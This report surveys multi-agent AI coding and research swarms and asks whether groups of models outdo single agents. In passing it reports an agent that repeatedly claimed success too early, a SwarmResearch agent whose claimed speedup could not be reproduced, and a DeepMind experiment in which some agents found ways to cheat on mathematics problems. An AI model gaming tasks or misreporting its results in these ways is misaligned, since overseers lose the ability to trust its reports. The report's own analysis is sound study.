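The compiler also had clear defects. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even when all of GCC's optimizations were switched off. It needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the code it generated for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Modular, an AI software company, reviewed the compiler and called it "a competent textbook implementation", like an early version from a strong team of undergraduates. The agents had no internet access, but they could draw on what the model had learned about existing compilers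 in training.

Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' working environment and did not direct their daily work. He found or wrote the tests, and when new features began to break old ones, he added checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes.

Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or small program. The kernel was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an existing compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the kernel failed, the fault was in that selection, and each agent could look for a different bug. The agents could work in parallel again only because a person had found a way to divide the problem using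 GCC.

Carlini doesn't report trying a single agent with the same $20,000 budget. He reports that the choice of model mattered a great deal. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but the compiler couldn't compile any large real project.

### A browser from two thousand

Cursor's web browser was a bigger project with a less certain result. Wilson Lin, the engineer who led it, began with a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of its work and repeatedly reported success too early. Newer models could build a simple browser, but he judged that one agent would take far too long to build a complete one.

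The first group design in Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* also failed. The agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file that only one agent could change at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. With no agent responsible for the whole project, they also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Carlini's agents had equal status as well, but each claimed its task in a separate file, which is probably why they weren't held up in the same way.

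Cursor then arranged the agents in a tree. A planner divides the goal and can start further planners for parts of it, while each worker completes one task and reports back. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview about the project, Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak and that they made nearly 30,000 commits (saved changes to the code) in total. The browser grew to more than a million lines of code and could display pages from Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly.

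The browser was unfinished, and Cursor had not set out to make a finished product. The agents had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because their engine for it wasn't ready. They had also used existing libraries for parts they might have written themselves, including page layout. Lin attributes this to his instructions, in which he never specified which libraries the agents had to avoid.

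Nobody could steer a run once it had started, and the longest run lasted about a week. But people rewrote the instructions between runs as they learned what had gone wrong, Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*. For example, the agents took "spec implementation" as a reason to spend time on obscure features, and they ignored speed until the instructions explicitly included it.

The agents could compare screenshots with reference images, and the Rust programming language catches many errors before a program runs. But the published accounts give no overall test score, so it's hard to say how good the browser was.

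The closest thing to a single-agent comparison comes from a sceptical programmer who, Willison reports, spent three days directing one coding agent to write a program that displays web pages. The program had 20,000 lines and used no outside Rust libraries, while Cursor's version had about 1.6 million lines. The comparison is informal, since a person guided the single agent and Cursor's project attempted more, but it suggests that much of what Cursor's browser demonstrated did not require thousands of agents.

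### A database from its manual

Cursor ran a much better test in July 2026, described in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original program, its code or its tests. Cursor then graded their database on millions of queries with known answers, from a test suite the agents had not been told about. SQLite's code is public, so the models may have learned some of it in training, but hiding the tests made it much harder to build something that only appeared to work.

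The experiment compared the browser project's coordination system with a new one, using the same models and four-hour limit. With the new system, four combinations of models scored between 73% and 85%. With the old one, scores ranged from 11% to 77%, and Cursor had to stop one run before the end of its second hour. All four runs with the new system later reached 100%.

The run that Cursor stopped, which used Grok 4.5 in every role, shows that a large group of agents can do a lot of work and make little progress. In two hours it made 68,000 commits, about 70 times as many as the new system made in the same time. It had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where two agents' changes to the same code clash, while the new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the stopped run, 1,173 agents edited the most contested file, and planners that had no information about each other built three separate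 packages for SQL, the database's query language.

Cursor's engineers had addressed these problems one by one:

- Planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the tree decided the same question.
- Agents recorded their decisions in shared documents, and the code that depended on a decision pointed back to its document.
- A neutral agent resolved merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.
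- Workers could flag a file that had grown too large, and an outside agent then split it up.

Because the models and the time limit stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the coordination system. The comparison also shows why the amount of code is a poor measure of what a swarm has achieved. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* lists other Cursor projects by size, including a Windows 7 emulator of 1.2 million lines and an Excel clone of 1.6 million. Those line counts don't measure how good the programs are.

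Costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565 for output of similar quality. When GPT-5.5 filled every role, the workers alone cost $9,373. When Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the rest, the workers cost $411. A detailed plan seems to have let a weaker model do most of the work.

The experiment does not show that a group was necessary. Lin mentions "solo" runs of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but Cursor graded them only informally, and they probably used more than one agent. "Solo" seems to mean that one model filled every role, because Lin presents the code from the solo Opus run as the swarm's output.

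### Four agents against four separate runs

The best-controlled experiments use optimization problems, where a program can score every attempt but nobody knows the best possible score. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repeatedly edit a program and submit it for scoring. The agents share a folder of all past attempts, notes on what worked, and reusable procedures, but don't message each other. After five attempts without improvement, the software prompts an agent to try something fundamentally different.

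One of the hardest problems was to make a small program finish in as few processor cycles as possible. The previous record was 1,363 cycles. One agent running on Opus 4.6 reached 1,350, and four agents with a shared folder reached 1,103. On another problem, packing irregular shapes into a grid, one agent scored 80.2 and four scored 84.2. With a weaker open model, MiniMax M2.5, four agents beat one on all 11 mathematical and computer-systems tasks, by 0.15% to 20.8%.

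Four agents do more work than one, so Qu and colleagues also compared the group with the best of four independent runs. The group won on all three problems they tested. They conclude that extra computing can't explain the gain, but this isn't certain for the cycle-counting problem, where the group submitted 596 attempts and the single agent 56, or about 224 over four runs. The shape-packing result is more convincing because the group made only 67 attempts, while four single runs would have made about 132. Attempts can use different numbers of tokens, but this result is still among the clearest evidence that agents can gain from reading each other's work.

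Building on other agents' programs seems to have helped. On the cycle-counting problem, 36% of attempts started from another agent's program, and these improved on the best score 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts. Part of that difference may arise because agents choose to copy programs that are already promising.

Notes also helped an agent working alone. When Qu and colleagues stopped the single agent from writing notes and procedures, its result worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601. This 251-cycle difference is about as large as the improvement from adding three more agents.

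### Keeping a swarm from agreeing too soon

Agents that share a folder may all start refining the same solution once they can see which one is ahead. Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *SWARMRESEARCH* with an orchestrator, the Shepherd, which sees summaries of all the work and decides which earlier solution each new agent should start from. Some agents begin with an empty context so that they will try new approaches, while others inherit the history of the solution they are refining. Each agent's work stays in a separate branch of the code, so a promising idea is kept even if another is ahead.

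The researchers compared SwarmResearch with a four-agent version of CORAL on 15 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and competitive programming. Both systems used Opus 4.6 and $50 per task. SwarmResearch did better on ten tasks, equally well on two and worse on three. Several of the differences were tiny, and each system had only one run per task, so luck could have decided some of the results.

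The study also included EvoX, an evolutionary method in which the model proposes changes and a separate search procedure selects which earlier programs to build on. Virk and colleagues say that SwarmResearch beat EvoX on 13 tasks and tied on one, but their table of scores shows 12 wins, one tie and two losses. EvoX cost only $23.50 per task on average.

None of these comparisons includes a single agent, but the CORAL study tested one, also running on Opus 4.6, on ten of the same tasks. The single agent's published scores were better than SwarmResearch's on five tasks, equal within rounding on three and worse on two. On transaction scheduling, for example, the single agent scored 4,566 and the swarm 4,367. The comparison is rough, because the studies set different budgets and Virk and colleagues got lower scores from CORAL than its developers had reported. But it gives no evidence that the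 swarm had an advantage over one well-equipped agent on these tasks.

A separate experiment isolated the orchestrator's contribution. Agents running on MiniMax M2.5 could make 60 attempts in total, either in a fixed arrangement, such as 20 agents with three attempts each, or as an orchestrator directed. The orchestrator ran on a stronger model but could only choose which solution to build on, not suggest ideas. It beat the best fixed arrangement on four of five tasks and added 7.7% to the tokens written. Every fixed arrangement had at least five agents, so this experiment also did not test one agent making all 60 attempts.

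Virk and colleagues did include a single agent in one longer case study. The task was to make a language model generate text faster by improving a method that drafts the next few tokens with little computation and has the main model check them. All the systems used Opus 4.8 and ran for roughly 12 hours.

| System | Speed compared with ordinary writing | Accuracy on 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
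| Ordinary writing | 1.00× | 65.8% |
| Starting program | 1.68× | – |
| Single agent | 1.80× | 65.8% |
| CORAL | 2.26× | 58.4% |
| SwarmResearch | 4.58× | 60.6% |

The single agent barely improved on the program it started with. The swarm's largest gain came from processing several questions at once, an established technique that its 23rd agent tried after starting again from the original program. The system was designed to encourage this kind of change of direction. But the comparison controlled for hours, not tokens, each system made only one attempt, and the swarm's speedup came with a loss of about five points of accuracy.

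### Ten thousand researchers

Few research problems have an automatic score. Asaria and colleagues at the company Transformer Lab built a much larger system for questions without one. In their "Research City", a few hundred persistent agents act as principal investigators. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, the investigators decide whether to propose a project, and three judge agents score the proposals. Each funded investigator then directs about a hundred agents.

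About 10,000 agents have done research in the system, though not all at the same time. By October 2026 they had produced about 150 proposals and a few tens of funded projects.

The mayor first asked for improvements in how language models learn from text. Several labs studied growing a large model from a smaller, already trained one. One lab reported that this method reached the same quality with about 30% less computing, even after including the computing used to train the small model. Its repeated runs gave very similar results, so chance is unlikely to explain the finding. But other labs in the system tested the claim and did not all agree, and no outside researchers had reviewed the papers.

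People also steered the work more than the idea of a self-governing society suggests. The mayor assigned no tasks but wrote each later call for proposals in response to the labs' papers, and these calls helped turn a vague aim into a precise question. Asaria and colleagues say they have not yet compared their society with a simple swarm or a central planner given the same amount of computing. They cite a smaller study in which 16 agents organized similarly produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget.

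### What kept the work moving

The table compares the engineering and research projects on the three conditions and on how the work developed over time.

| Project | Automatic check | Human contribution | Single-agent comparison | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Test suites | Tests, and a way to divide the kernel | None | Slowed as fixes broke older features |
| Browser | Partial | Instructions rewritten between runs | Informal | Continued for a week, but left parts unfinished |
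| SQLite | Hidden test suite | A redesigned coordination system | None with a formal grade | Reached 100% |
| CORAL | Score for every attempt | Scoring program and reminders | Four independent runs | Went on improving where one agent levelled off |
| SwarmResearch | Score for every attempt | Rules for the orchestrator | One case study, matched on hours | Gains were shrinking when the $50 ran out |
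| Research City | None for its main claim | Calls for proposals | None | Labs still disagree |

Progress lasted longest where a program could check whether a change had helped. Anthropic's game-building swarms had no comparable check for whether a game was fun, and their games were poor. A check also has to let agents work on different things. Carlini's agents could detect that the kernel wouldn't compile, but they made little progress until they could test separate parts of it.

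A good score can be misleading. One of SwarmResearch's agents reported a new sampling method that seemed to speed up the language model, and it offered a plausible explanation. Virk and colleagues repeated the test with other random settings and could not reproduce the result. They warn that a swarm produces ideas faster than people can carefully review them.

Agents may also cheat on a task deliberately. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review reported on a Google DeepMind experiment in which some agents working on mathematics problems developed ways to cheat and others acted as whistleblowers, according to a summary by Newsroom America.

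## Can a group of weaker models outdo the strongest single model?

Most of the largest groups ran copies of one leading model, so their results depended heavily on how good that model was. If general capability is to come from groups instead of from stronger models, a group has to do something that no available single model can. It has to pass three thresholds:

- **The best member.** The group does better than any of its members working alone.
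- **The best available model.** It also does better than the strongest single model a user could choose instead.
- **An acceptable cost.** The strongest model couldn't match the group for the same money, and someone would actually pay the price.

Suppose three small models solve 50, 45 and 40 of 100 problems, at one cent per problem, and the strongest model available solves 70 at ten cents. A team of the small models that solves 60 beats its best member but not the strongest model. A larger team that solves 74 beats both. But if that team costs 40 cents per problem, the strongest model could make four attempts for the same money. If that raised its score to 76, it would beat the team at equal cost. The score a team needs to beat the strongest model also rises whenever a developer releases a better one.

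### Small agents against a larger model

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. An orchestrator plans the work and delegates to three subagents, which search the web, run code and read files. They compared the team mainly with Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, working alone with the same tools. The table shows accuracy in percent with reasoning switched on for the single agents and the orchestrator.

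| Benchmark | 8B alone | 8B team | 32B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web searches and other tools) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop questions) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The team did better than its own model working alone on all five tests, though on GAIA the difference was only two questions out of 165. It beat the larger model on one test, tied on one and lost on three. In the workshop abstract, the researchers wrote that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger models on tasks like GAIA's, but in the revised paper they write only that such teams can do so.

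The team won only on AIME, where the orchestrator made no tool calls, so no subagent took part. A memory system helped by giving the orchestrator a short summary of its plan and progress. Without it, the AIME score fell from 55.0% to 36.7%. The 32B agent didn't have this memory system, although a single agent could use one too.

The time savings are more impressive. The team took an average of 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 34.3 for the 32B agent and 24.8 for the 8B model alone. Most of the saving therefore came from the team's design rather than the smaller model. The orchestrator read short summaries, while the single agents reread their whole history. Even with subagents of only 1.7 billion parameters, the team scored 23.0% on GAIA, which suggests that planning limited the system more than execution did.

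But Qwen3-32B was far from the strongest model available. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 with a search helper scored 37.6% on 165 GAIA tasks. *AgentOrchestra* (2025), a multi-agent system, reached 93.3% on the benchmark's validation set, the same set the small team attempted. The small team is a cheap way to match a mid-sized model, but its results don't show that weak models can outperform the best ones.

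### Mixing different models

A group might do better if its members were different models with different strengths. The best-known early evidence comes from models that are now several generations old. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced mixture-of-agents, a method of combining drafts in layers. Wunderlich and colleagues later tested the method with copies of one model, but the original mixture used six different open models. Wang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each reply with one of its own.

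After an adjustment for length, the mixture won 65.1% of these comparisons, GPT-4o won 57.5%, and WizardLM, the mixture's strongest member, won 51.3%. A group of weaker models thus passed the first two thresholds on this test, but the test measures which reply a judge prefers, not whether an answer is right. On MT-Bench, another judged test, GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher than the mixture (9.31 to 9.25 out of 10).

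Wang and colleagues believed variety was important. A smaller version of their system scored 61.3% with drafts from six different models and 56.7% with six drafts from one model. But that one model seems to have been Qwen1.5-110B, which was weaker than WizardLM. When WizardLM supplied all the drafts, the score was 63.8%, higher than with the mixture.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Six drafts from WizardLM scored 65.7%, and a two-layer mixture of six models scored 59.1%. They then tried a case that should favour mixing, using three small models specialized in general knowledge, code and mathematics. They compared 13 mixtures with repeated answers from the best specialist for each subject. The averages below combine scores on the three subjects.

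| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 60.0% |
| One answer from the right specialist | 61.7% |
| Six answers from the right specialist, combined | 62.7% |

Even a single answer from the right specialist did better than any mixture. In over 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that variety and quality both helped, but the results were more sensitive to quality. A weaker model adds variety but also worse drafts.

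These results are evidence against blending models' answers, but not against using specialist models. A system that sends each question to the right specialist still uses several models, though it needs a way to identify that specialist. When Li and colleagues combined the three subjects into one test, two of the mixtures beat repeated answers from one model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

It is also unclear how often different models make different errors. Li and colleagues measured how much the answers varied, but two answers can differ and still share the same mistake. In Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams, members were often right on different questions, but two runs of one model would also differ somewhat by chance. A clearer test would compare the overlap in errors between two models with the overlap between two runs of one model.

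### A million steps without an error

On some tasks, two runs of the same model make hardly any of the same errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps of a puzzle and found no step that it got wrong both times. When errors are this independent, voting across runs can remove nearly all of them.

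The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution succeeded with five or six disks and then failed almost completely. The new system, MAKER, used a separate group of agents for every move:

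1. The software gives a fresh agent the strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. The agent returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs of confused reasoning.
4. It keeps asking fresh agents until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position becomes the starting point for the next move.

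If one agent is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the vote picks the right move is:

*chance per step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)*

The chance of completing the whole task is this per-step chance raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows the result for 20 disks if each agent is right 99.9% of the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of an error per step | Chance of no errors in the whole task |
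|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system completed every move correctly. This took at least three model calls per move, or more than three million in total. The votes needed per step grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly larger leads.

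The method works only if someone knows the steps in advance. Here the researchers supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step, so the agents only had to follow a plan. The steps also have to be small. If each agent made 1,000 moves at a time, it would get them all right only 37% of the time, and the cost would be about 2.7 times as high by the researchers' formula. At 10,000 moves per agent, the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high.

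Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare. The software counted two votes as the same only if they matched exactly, which is simple for "move disk 3 to peg 2". A proof or a report can continue in many good ways, so the votes would scatter, as they seem to have done for agents working on websites. Some steps may also be much harder than average. One move in the Hanoi run took 18 rounds of voting, and if most agents agreed on a wrong answer at even one step, the whole task would fail.

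Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution that a single agent can't reach. That is true only for models without tools because, as they acknowledge, a short program solves the puzzle, and an ordinary coding agent could write one. They are now trying to get agents to find the steps themselves, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

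### Problems that no single agent solved

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from problems where nobody knows the steps. The agents had no assigned roles and shared discoveries through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of communicating agents succeeded about as often as four times as many agents working independently, and this advantage grew as teams got larger. The teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could. Even so, the best result was only 8% of tasks.

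In another test, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had to write the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits with high accuracy. Working together, they got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate runs and 2,461 for the best known human solution. Park and colleagues found that independent agents could do better than cooperating ones when computing was limited or there was no clear measure of progress. They mainly compared teams with independent agents, not with one agent that spends the whole team's tokens in a single long run.

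The most famous result from a large group is in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, settling one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system built on an unreleased model. OpenAI also published a version of the proof that a computer can check.

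OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to a New York Times report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first ones started. The agents were working on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, so some of the 10,000 may not have worked on this proof.

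These figures rule out a single answer from a single model. They can't show how much the agents relied on each other's discoveries, or whether the same number of separate attempts would have succeeded. OpenAI also partly credits a "step change in performance" of the model itself.

A much smaller effort was under way at the same time. Willison reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked in this area for almost a year with help from Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on his Codex sessions and says he got no answer. Until that is settled, it is hard to say how much of the proof the agents found on their own.

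### General intelligence as a patchwork

Researchers at Google DeepMind think a network of limited agents could become generally capable before any single model does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this patchwork AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Their argument runs as follows:

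1. Single agents have uneven abilities. They can reason at the level of a PhD on one problem and make a trivial mistake on the next.
2. Agents with different training, tools and instructions have different gaps.
3. An agent that can find and hire others can use their abilities to fill its own gaps.
4. The strongest models are too expensive for most tasks, so there will be demand for many cheaper specialists and for software that directs work to them.

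The network could then do everything, even though no single member could. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this might happen suddenly, if someone introduced a much better orchestrator, and might go unnoticed at first. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across many subjects. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and expect the next large jump in intelligence to be "plural, social".

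Some of the premises are already out of date. Tomašev and colleagues argue that single agents fall short, citing measurements in which most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Leading agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single agents become more capable, fewer tasks require a network of them.

In their main example, a financial report, one agent searches, another extracts figures from documents, a third runs calculations and an orchestrator writes the summary. A single agent with all those tools could do every part. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis, but every agent had the same tools, so complementary skills can't explain the gain.

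The economic argument has better support. Żywot and colleagues' small team matched a larger model on GAIA in far less time, and Cursor cut the cost of its SQLite project by giving most of the work to a cheaper model. These cases show that groups can do the same work faster or at lower cost, but not that they can do work that was previously impossible. Park and colleagues' result is closer to the proposed warning sign, but it involves one task and copies of one model, whereas a patchwork would need to succeed across many subjects.

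Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to coordinate better than people, because agents can exchange information quickly and may all be copies of one model. So far, though, agents have often left out decisive facts, and copies have tended to make the same choices. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with each other as independent peers.

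### Speed or intelligence?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that adding agents will lead to superintelligence. He accepts that parallel agents solve many problems faster, but argues that they add much less intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He finds that the gains in intelligence shrink very quickly as groups grow and may stop altogether. He thinks even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

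Naam finds that the gains in real experiments are far smaller than those assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. One of his charts covers up to 100 agents, and another extends the curves to a billion, far beyond any experiment. He acknowledges that he has less data than he would like and expects to revise his conclusion as more arrives.

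Naam also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This shows that more AI activity doesn't produce proportionally more research, but it isn't a test of larger groups. Experiments also need computing power, which could have limited their number however many agents were available. Park and colleagues' results are the most direct challenge to Naam, since their teams solved a problem that single agents could not, and larger teams gained more from communication.

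Others find similar diminishing returns but disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI suggests that once AI automates research, limits on dividing up the work could matter much more, because the supply of researchers would grow so fast. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, Toby Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to do equally well, but could finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Clark takes this to mean that swarms could make an intelligence explosion more likely.

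Ord's estimate also shows why speed and intelligence are hard to separate. If the pattern held for 10,000 agents, which is four tenfold increases from one, they would do as much as one agent working 81 to 625 times as long. A problem that they solved in 88 hours would then take a single agent between ten months and six years, if it could keep track of its work for that long. Nobody has tested the pattern at that size. But if the problem did take one agent six years, a developer who wanted an answer this year couldn't get it from a single agent.
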